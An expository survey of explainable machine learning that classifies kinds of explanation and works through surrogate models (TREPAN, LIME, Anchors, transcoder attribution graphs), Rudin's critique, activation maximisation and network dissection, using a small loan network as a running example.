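# Kinds of explanation in machine learning: what they explain, how they are produced, and whom they suit

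## What explanations explain and how they are produced

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that tries to make trained models and their decisions understandable to people. It is needed because models such as those for credit scoring or image recognition learn their rules from data instead of having engineers write them. A model built this way can be highly accurate even though nobody, including its makers, can say why it gave a particular answer.

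Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give several reasons for explaining a model's predictions. Explanations can expose errors that a high test score hides. Around 1900, a horse named Clever Hans became famous for seeming to do sums, but it was picking up the answers from the questioner's reactions. Similarly, the winning entry in one image-recognition contest identified horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. Researchers now call a model that gets right answers from an accidental cue in the data a *Clever Hans predictor*. Scientists may also care more about the pattern a model has found, such as one between genes and a disease, than about its predictions. A person denied a loan by a bank's model may have a legal claim to know why.

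*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 37 cancer experts who rated accuracy and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. On that view, a tool that has performed well in clinical trials does not need to explain every prediction.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) draws on 30 surveys published since 2022, which together cover more than 100 explanation algorithms. Writers disagree about terminology. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some treat "interpretability" as a precondition of "explainability", some reverse the relation, and others use the words as synonyms. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, use "interpretability" for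 a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the reasons behind an output, and they note that NIST, the US standards institute, reverses these definitions. The term "explanation" can cover both meanings.

### A model small enough to check by hand

A trained model is a function that takes in numbers and returns a score. The numbers it takes in are the *input features*, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or the amount of cement in a concrete mix. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write this as f: ℝᵈ → ℝ, meaning that the function f turns d features into one number. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a decision. The output is called the model's *prediction*, even when it isn't about the future.

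In a neural network the calculation passes through layers of simple units called *neurons*. A neuron of a common type multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's *activation* for that input. A trained network's *learned representation* is the way it encodes its inputs in such activations. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases step by step until the outputs come close to the known answers for a collection of examples, the training data. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of these adjustable values. A single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar (2025) points out in *Methods Overview* that no human can follow the exact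 path from input to output through so many steps.

A much smaller network makes it possible to see what an explanation method does. Suppose that a bank trains one on its past loans and that it ends up with two input features and two neurons between input and output. Income, x₁, and savings, x₂, each run from 0 to 2 on a scale of the bank's own. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

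f = h₁ − h₂

and the bank approves the loan if the score f is at least 1.5.

When income and savings add up to 2 or less, the neuron h₂ stays at zero and the score is their sum. Above 2, h₂ rises as fast as h₁, so their increases cancel and the score stays at 2. The network therefore equals min(2, x₁ + x₂), the smaller of 2 and the sum. The results for two applicants, Ada and Ben, are as follows.

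| Applicant | Income x₁ | Savings x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Score f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | approved |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refused |

Ada is on the flat part of the function, where a small change in income makes no difference to the score, and Ben is on the slope, where it does. The example includes a flat part because some widely used methods fail to credit features once the output has reached its ceiling, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) showed with a very similar network whose score levels off at 1. The formula min(2, x₁ + x₂) is simple enough to understand without a special technique, so anyone can check a method's explanation against it.

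### Built in or added later, one case or all, from inside or outside

Most introductions to the field sort explanations by a few standard distinctions, one of which is whether the explanation comes with the model. An explanation is *built in*, or intrinsic, when people can inspect the model directly, as they can with a short decision tree or a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. Most techniques for large language models are post hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026). Being built in is a matter of degree. Molnar observes that a regression with hundreds of features is hardly understandable as a whole, though a reader can still make sense of one coefficient at a time.

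Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, such as Ben's refusal, and a *global* one concerns the model's behaviour across all applicants. One global technique looks for the input that gives the highest possible score. In the loan network, that is any applicant whose income and savings add up to 2 or more. This correctly describes the model's ideal customer but explains little about what counted for or against Ben. Samek and colleagues make the same point about cases near the decision boundary in general.

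Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. *Model-agnostic* methods need only the ability to feed in inputs and read off outputs, while *model-specific* methods use the model's internals. The access required varies by degree, as Samek and colleagues show with three methods. Occlusion, which blanks out part of an input and records the change in the score, works even on a model behind an online service. Integrated gradients requires the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes, and adds it up along a path from a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network, requires access to the individual layers. A developer at the bank can use all three methods, but an outside auditor who can only submit test applications is limited to occlusion.

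Innani and colleagues treat these distinctions as independent, so classifying a method on one does not determine its classification on the others. Even so, most methods in their field, the analysis of tissue images, are post hoc, model-specific and local.

The distinctions are also less firm than the definitions suggest. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of a method that scores features for single predictions, whose results an analyst can combine into a global picture. A simple model that is understandable by design can also serve as a post-hoc stand-in for a complicated one. Molnar starts from a linear regression, which has a built-in explanation. Multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting that feature's average effect in the data gives Shapley values, which textbooks usually class as a post-hoc, model-agnostic method. It therefore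 seems better to apply these labels to a particular use of a method than to the method itself.

A larger gap in the scheme is that none of the labels determines what an explanation is about. A local, post-hoc explanation of Ben's refusal might give one number for his income and another for his savings, or it might identify the past borrowers whose records most influenced his score.

### The 2019 framework

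Samek and Müller offered a fuller scheme in the opening chapter of a book on explaining deep networks. Their scheme classifies explanations by whom they are for, what role they play and what information they contain. They separately group the methods by how they work.

The *recipient* is the person or body an explanation is for. An ordinary user may be content with a coarse picture that marks the most relevant region of an image. A developer who wants to repair the model needs all the detail at the highest resolution, including the evidence against the prediction. In medicine, a patient might learn that the model reacted to high blood sugar, and a doctor that it found an unusual relation between several blood values. A hospital or a drug regulator would be more interested in patterns across many patients. These explanations assume that the recipient understands the features. Samek and colleagues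 give the example of a model that predicts the strength of concrete. Anyone can follow an explanation based on cement and water, but one based on "superplasticizer" is for specialists.

*Role* has two sides. The first is the question that the method answers. It may explain the prediction as it stands, even a wrong one. It may look for evidence for a chosen class, such as the correct one. Or it may compare two possible outcomes and explain why the model labelled a picture a car and not a truck. These questions are easy to confuse. Samek and Müller object that sensitivity analysis, a popular gradient-based technique, explains how the prediction would change, not the prediction itself. Ada's case shows that "What would a small change do?" and "Where does the score come from?" can have different correct answers. A small change in her income would not change her score, but with no income and no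 savings her score would be 0 instead of 2.

Role also covers what people want the explanation for. They may want to check a prediction before acting on it, improve the model, shrink it by removing parts that do little, or certify it. Samek and Müller also mention legal uses, but leave the details to future work.

*Information content* is what the explanation is about, and the framework has four kinds:

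- Learned representations: what a neuron or group of neurons has come to encode. A typical example is an artificial image that shows what a network has learned about the category "car". In the loan network, the matter to explain would be what h₁ and h₂ each stand for.
- Individual predictions: why this input got this output. The usual form is an *attribution*, a set of scores for how much each feature counted towards one output. For one sample of concrete that the model expected to be weak, low cement content and young age counted towards weakness, and a large amount of blast furnace slag counted against it. Drawn over an image, an attribution is a *heatmap*.
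- Model behaviour: the strategies that a model follows across many cases, such as looking for a horse and rider in some pictures and for a watermark in others.
- Representative examples: the training data that help to account for what the model does. Since the interest lies mainly in the data that shaped the model, "influential examples" is the clearer name. An example can be typical of the data without having had much effect on the model.

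The methods also fall into four families. A *surrogate* is a simpler model fitted to imitate the complex one, either around a single case or for all cases, and then read in its place. Methods based on *local perturbations* change the input and observe how the model responds. Samek and Müller include gradients here, as the response to a very small change, and also searches for the input that produces the strongest response. *Propagation* starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input features. A *meta-explanation* comes from analysing many individual explanations together, or from relating units inside the network to concepts that people recognise.

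Explanations can be classified separately by what they explain and by how they are produced. The table gives one example for each combination that has a well-known method. Most placements follow Samek and Müller. The entries for the global surrogate and permutation importance come from Molnar's overview, and the entry for Concept Relevance Propagation comes from *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026).

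| What it explains | Surrogate | Local perturbation | Propagation | Meta-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned representations | – | Activation maximisation: search for the input that excites a neuron most | Concept Relevance Propagation: trace the score back through chosen internal units | Network dissection: match neurons with human concepts |
| One prediction | LIME: fit a simple model around one input | Occlusion: hide a feature and record the change in score | Layer-wise relevance propagation: trace the score back to the features | – |
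| Overall behaviour | Global surrogate: fit a simple model to all cases | Permutation importance: shuffle a feature across the data and record the rise in error | – | Spectral relevance analysis: sort many heatmaps into clusters |
| Influential examples | – | – | – | – |

In the row for one prediction, a surrogate, an occlusion test and a propagation method can all explain Ben's refusal, and their explanations may or may not agree. In the propagation column, the same basic procedure can show how much Ben's income counted or what an internal unit responds to. Knowing how an explanation was produced is therefore not enough to know what it explains.

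The bottom row is empty because Samek and Müller name influential examples as a kind of content, but their survey does not cover the methods for finding them. Those methods also do not fit the four families well. Influence functions, the best-known of them, estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for more or less, so they perturb the training data rather than Ben's application.

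Other methods fit their cells only loosely. Permutation importance counts as a local perturbation method only on a loose reading of "local", because it exchanges values across the whole dataset. The meta-explanation column is the weakest part of the scheme because a method qualifies for it partly by what it explains (general patterns or human concepts), so the two axes are not fully independent there. The method families have also been less stable than the categories of what is explained. Samek and Müller discuss SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an input, alongside the surrogates, but remark that it could just as well count as a gradient method. Schnake and colleagues, including Müller, now divide attribution methods into occlusion, gradient and propagation families, which gives gradient methods a family of their own.

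Samek and Müller acknowledged in 2019 that there was no agreed definition of explanation, and Zhong's review finds that there still isn't one. The framework is a way to sort explanations, and it includes no test of whether a given explanation is true of the model.

### What Ben, the developer and the regulator want to know

Ben has received a letter refusing him a loan. Zhong notes that people in his position want to know why they were refused, whether the decision was fair and what they could change to get a different one. Ben might ask whether his income or his lack of savings counted against him, and by how much. He might also ask what would have got him the loan.

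European Union law gives such questions some weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on one of its judgments, concerns a mobile phone operator that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that those responsible for the automated decision must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which personal data were used and how. It added that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. By that standard, the bank could not satisfy Ben by sending him the three equations of the loan network, although they describe it completely.

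The bank's developer already has the equations, the weights and the training data. Her questions are more about the model than about any one applicant. She wants to know what h₂ does that h₁ does not, and whether the network treats a unit of income and a unit of savings alike for everybody. She also wants to know why the score stops rising at 2. The richest past borrowers may have been no better at repaying than the merely comfortable, or there may have been some accident in the records. If it was an accident, she wants to know which past loans were responsible.

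A regulator looks at the bank from outside and considers many applicants together. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers. What the regulator asks depends on the law. The loan network has no input for sex or ethnic origin, but it can still refuse one group far more often than another if income and savings are unevenly spread between groups. American credit rules used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's briefing, reports that a rule in force since 21 July 2026 has expressly removed that test. Regulators elsewhere may still ask whom the network refuses and how often. Any regulator may also ask whether the bank's own staff understand the model, and whether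 the network's score actually depended on the reasons the bank gave Ben.

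## Simple stand-in models, from the 1990s

One of the oldest ways to explain a neural network is to replace it with something readable. By the early 1990s, several researchers were working on *rule extraction*. They were trying to translate trained networks into if-then rules that would make the same decisions, so that people could study the rules instead of the weights. In the terms of the 2019 framework, the extracted rules are a global surrogate.

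Many early methods worked only on networks with a special design or training procedure. Others treated each neuron as either on or off and listed the combinations of inputs that turned it on. In their mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik report that methods of this type typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

### Growing a tree by querying the network

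Their own algorithm, TREPAN, which is also the main contribution of Craven's doctoral thesis (1996), builds a decision tree without looking inside the network. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is income at least 1?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

Programs that learn trees directly from data run short of examples as the tree grows, because each question splits the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by making up new cases and having the network label them, so it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing any question, however deep in the tree. It extends the tree at the point where the most cases arrive and the tree imitates the network worst. A branch ends when the network gives the same decision for nearly all the cases that reach it, and in Craven and Shavlik's experiments the whole tree stopped at 15 questions.

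TREPAN's made-up cases can be unrealistic because it draws each feature's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. If income and savings usually rise together, some cases will describe people who hardly exist, with high incomes and no savings or the reverse. The tree may then include questions that only help it imitate the network on cases nobody needs explained.

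Craven and Shavlik measured both *accuracy*, the share of test cases a model decides correctly, and *fidelity*, the share on which the tree's decision matches the network's, whether or not the network is right. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the data alone.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
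| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a DNA task) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task, the tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network's predictions. It was a decent classifier, but anyone who used it to explain the network would have been misled in about one case in seven. TREPAN's trees were also small, with an average of 10 questions for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik used size to measure comprehensibility and did not test whether people understood the trees.

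The loan network shows what a fidelity figure can hide. Take the nine applicants whose income and savings are each 0, 1 or 2. The network approves the six whose total is at least 2 and refuses the other three. The best rule with a single question agrees with it on 7 of the 9, and two rules do equally well:

- "Approve if income is at least 1" goes wrong on the applicant with income 1 and no savings, and on the one with savings 2 and no income.
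- "Approve if savings are at least 1" goes wrong on the applicant with savings 1 and no income, and on the one with income 2 and no savings.

The network treats income and savings exactly alike, but a reader given only the income rule would conclude that the bank cares about income, and one given only the savings rule would conclude that it cares about savings instead. Both rules have a fidelity of 78%, so we cannot use fidelity to choose between them. The income rule would also wrongly approve Ben.

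TREPAN can do better because it allows questions of the form "Are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?" Suppose the four conditions are income at least 1, income at least 2, savings at least 1 and savings at least 2. A rule that approves anyone who meets at least two of them matches the network's decision for all nine applicants. But if incomes and savings are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the same rule agrees with the network only about 53% of the time. For example, it refuses someone with income 1.9 and savings 0.9, whom the network approves. A rule that approved everyone would agree 72% of the time. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases were used to measure it.

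Palar, Saves and colleagues point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) that engineers use "surrogate" in another sense, to mean a fast imitation of a slow simulation. Such an imitation may be just as hard to understand as the original.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

A short tree may be too crude for a complicated model, but a simple description might still hold near one particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works as follows:

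1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Each component is either present (1) or absent (0), whatever form the model's own input features take.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random sets of components. An absent patch might become plain grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
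4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores, so that close copies count for more than distant ones. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of the input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, G is the collection of simple models allowed as explanations, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

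L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy is written as z in the form the model takes and as z′ in ones and zeros. Each copy's weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of components in an explanation, at 10 in most of their experiments.

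Ada has income 2 and savings 1. If "absent" means zero, there are four combinations to try. Weighting all four equally and allowing the linear model a constant term produces the following fit.

| Income | Savings | Network's score | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 2 | 2.25 |
| present | absent | 2 | 1.75 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.75 |
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.25 |

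The linear model is 0.25 + 1.5 × income + 0.5 × savings, where each feature is now 1 or 0. Ada's income gets a weight of 1.5 and her savings 0.5. With two features and equally weighted rows, these are also the Shapley values. The fit is off by 0.25 in every row, including Ada's, because no linear model can reproduce a score that levels off.

The weights also depend on the choice of neighbourhood. If a copy counts half as much for each feature removed, the weights fall to 1.33 and 0.33. If the copies differ from Ada only by small amounts of income and savings, every copy scores 2 and both weights are 0. All these results are correct, but the first two concern the loss of a whole feature and the last concerns a small change.

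Ben has no savings to remove, so the on/off version gives his income a weight of 1 and his savings a weight of 0. A fit to small changes gives both a weight of 1. He could learn only from the second fit that more savings could help.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged such limits. Removing patches of a photograph can never explain a model that recognises old pictures by their sepia tone, and a linear model may fit badly even near the case being explained. They suggested measuring the fit and reporting it with the explanation. They also judged the method fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and finds that random sampling is one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

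The original paper's strongest evidence for LIME came from a test where the right answer was known. The researchers trained classifiers that used at most 10 features for any review, and LIME found over 90% of those features on average. The classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees, so the test does not show how well LIME works on a deep network.

In their best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Samek and Müller list this case among the Clever Hans predictors found in current deep networks, but Ribeiro and colleagues created the flaw on purpose. The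 experiment shows that people can use LIME to spot a gross error, but it did not measure how common such errors are.

A less artificial example used a standard collection of newsgroup messages. A classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy on web pages about the same subjects was only 57%.

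### Rules with a stated range

LIME doesn't show which other applicants Ada's weights of 1.5 and 0.5 apply to. In 2018 the same three researchers proposed Anchors, which replaces the weights with an if-then rule meant to hold for every case that meets its conditions. A rule's *precision* is the share of cases meeting its conditions that receive the same decision as the case being explained. Its *coverage* is the share of all cases that meet its conditions. Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision almost certainly exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%.

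The rule "income at least 1" covers six of the nine applicants, including Ada, but the network approves only five of those six, so the rule's precision is 83%. "Income at least 2" has perfect precision and covers three. "Income at least 1 and savings at least 1" also has perfect precision and covers four, so it is the better anchor for Ada's approval. For Ben's refusal, "income at most 1 and no savings" has perfect precision but covers only two applicants.

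These rules are easier to use correctly than a set of weights, since Ben can see at once whether his neighbour's case falls under his rule. They also contain less information, and Ada's anchor doesn't show that income alone would have been enough for her. Precision and coverage, like fidelity, depend on which cases the method samples. Near a complicated decision boundary, the only precise rule may be so narrow that it covers little more than the case itself.

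### Replacement models for language models

A linear model with ten weights explains little about how a large language model completes a sentence. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have therefore built much bigger surrogates that imitate the language model's internal steps as well as its output.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual design, the *transformer*, attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and blocks of ordinary neurons called MLPs process it at each position. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLP blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network with far more units, trained so that only a few are active at once. A transcoder resembles the sparse autoencoders used to study learned representations,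 but it imitates a computation instead of re-describing activations. Its units are called "features", although they are not input features like Ada's income. One might respond to the word "digital", another to sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9.

Each transcoder feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

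a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

where x(ℓ) is what the layer receives, a(ℓ) holds the activations of the transcoder features, and E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training makes ŷ(ℓ) as close as possible to the true MLP output and adds a penalty for activity. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

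Swapping every MLP block for its imitation produces the *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer language model, the best version's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the share on ordinary text is probably higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still gives about 50% for full replacement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own experiments and with different transcoders, so the two numbers are not comparable.

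Ameisen and colleagues use a *local replacement model* to explain a single prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the original model produced and add a correction at each point for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The result matches the original exactly, but this is no evidence that the explanation is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the corrections absorb everything the transcoders miss.

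The explanation is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features, the corrections and the likely outputs. Each arrow's value is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the values of the arrows entering a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, typically removing nine in ten nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

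For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the rough size of the answer. To test whether the original model worked this way, the researchers altered features in it. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, which has no similarly simple explanation.

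More systematic tests gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of switching the first feature off. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

The graphs leave out some computations entirely. In one example, the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 listed as option B, and it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year. That step depends on how much weight attention gives each part of the prompt, which the method takes as given.

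Anthropic released tools for making such graphs in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and others have since built on the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on two small models. This score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces to the prompt's tokens rather than to corrections. It measures how complete the graph is, but a complete graph can still describe the wrong mechanism.

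Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example of how that happens. The original model computes absolute values, treating each number in a list separately. When one list made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature that recognised that list and produced the whole answer at once. The outputs were right, but the original had no such feature. Olah calls the note very preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a related fault, using a model of simple logical operations whose true workings were known. The transcoder replaced a calculation in several steps with a set of one-step shortcuts. The training penalty encourages this, because it rises only slightly when a feature that is already active writes to more layers.

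In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked whether transcoders were needed. They studied 13 openly available ones, all of the simpler kind that imitates a single layer. In late layers, features that closely copied one neuron of the original model typically accounted for about half of all activity. Most of the other features changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In one test with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in the second run. Keeping just the most active neurons of the original model, with a small trained correction, reproduced its predictions better than the transcoders did.

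Transcoders did reconstruct the layer's output more closely, and they had features for specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picked out. Shabalin and Piotrowski have evidence from two small models on the cross-layer version that Anthropic used, and they call that evidence preliminary. Still, it seems safest to use an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues say they do.

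### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that using stand-in models to explain important decisions is a mistake, because explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is one of them.

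A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. The two one-question rules for the loan network raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

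Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read in the first place. She argues that this usually does not reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income, although many researchers assume that it does. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

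Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, accept that explanations added afterwards can be untrue to the model, but they question the sharp line between black boxes and readable models. They see opacity as a matter of degree that depends on who is looking. This weakens any rule that requires a "readable" model without specifying the reader, but it does not justify a surrogate that gives false reasons.

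Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is also too strong for explanations that cover only part of a model. Ben's anchor is true of every applicant it covers, although nobody could reconstruct the network from it. Rudin's point about the 90% match applies when people use a surrogate outside the range where anyone has checked it.

The evidence on accuracy doesn't fully support either side. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the networks were between 1.4 and 3 percentage points more accurate than the trees extracted from them, but the extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's trees on all four tasks. A surrogate can therefore provide the readable model that Rudin wants, if the bank or court then uses it instead of the network to make the decisions. Programs for finding short rule lists have improved since the 1990s.

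Her remedy cannot be used for large language models, because nobody has a readable model that can do the same work. It is easy to use for the loan network, where the bank can replace the neurons with the formula min(2, x₁ + x₂) and show Ben the actual calculation.

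## What a network has learned, from 2009

The bank's developer wanted to know what h₂ does that h₁ does not. She can work that out from the equations, but nobody can do the same for a network with millions of neurons, and a surrogate for the whole network doesn't answer the question. Researchers have therefore developed methods for finding out what one part of a network encodes. They first studied single neurons, then directions that span many neurons, then units that a second network extracts, and in 2026 they turned to English descriptions of whole activations.

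### The input that excites a neuron most

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced *activation maximisation*, a search for the input that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives the problem as

x* = arg max over x of a(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for the input x. Unlike training, this search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. It starts from some image, uses the gradient to find which small changes to the pixels would raise the activation, makes those changes, and repeats until the activation stops rising. The result is a new image that need not resemble anything in the training data.

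In the loan network, where income and savings each range from 0 to 2, the input (2, 2) drives h₂ to its highest activation, 2. The developer would conclude that h₂ responds to rich applicants. The same input also drives h₁ highest, so the method doesn't show that any income or savings activates h₁, while h₂ activates only when the two sum to more than 2. The search can also get stuck. If it starts from Ben, at (1, 0), no small change activates h₂, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves, whereas from Ada, at (2, 1), it climbs to (2, 2).

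Without the upper limit of 2, the search would never end, because more money always means a higher h₂. Pixels do have limits, but an image has so many of them that the search can excite a neuron with a great number of tiny changes that look like noise to a person. Researchers therefore use *regularisation*, which subtracts a penalty R(x) for implausible inputs:

x* = arg max over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

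The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the developer removes the upper limits and uses the penalty x₁² + x₂². With λ = 0.1, h₂'s best input is (5, 5), and with λ = 0.2 it is (2.5, 2.5). With any λ above 0.25, it is (0, 0), an applicant for whom h₂ outputs 0. The best input therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the neuron.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties in the search for images that strongly activate a neuron, because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognisable pictures. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) limited the search to images that a second network, trained to generate pictures, could produce. The results looked almost real, which makes them easier to interpret but also makes it harder to tell which details come from the neuron and which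 from the generator.

Later tests raised doubts about activation maximisation. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two photographs would excite part of an image network more. People who had seen synthetic images made by the method were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People who had seen ordinary photographs that strongly excited the same part were right 92% of the time. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the method produced pictures the researchers had chosen, although the networks handled ordinary photographs almost as before. A convincing picture is therefore weak evidence of how a neuron responds to real inputs.

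### Matching neurons with labelled concepts

Someone still has to interpret a synthetic picture. *Network dissection*, which David Bau and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead compares each neuron with a fixed list of concepts. It needs images in which people have outlined every instance of each concept, such as every lamp or striped surface. In the usual kind of image network, a neuron computes an activation at each position in the image, so researchers can lay its active region over the outlines.

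For each unit, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. M(x) is the region of image x above the threshold, and L(x) is the region that people labelled with the concept. The match is the *intersection over union*:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Both sums run over all the images. The numerator is the area the two regions share and the denominator is the area either covers, so a perfect match scores 1. Each unit gets the label of its best-matching concept, and Bau and colleagues counted it as a detector if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit can pass even if most of its active region lies outside the concept.

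"Network Dissection" (2017) found neurons that detected objects, parts and textures in networks trained only to classify whole scenes. It also tested random combinations of a layer's neurons that together kept all the layer's information, and far fewer of these matched a concept than the single neurons did. This was evidence for the single neuron as a unit of meaning, since random combinations should otherwise have matched concepts just as often.

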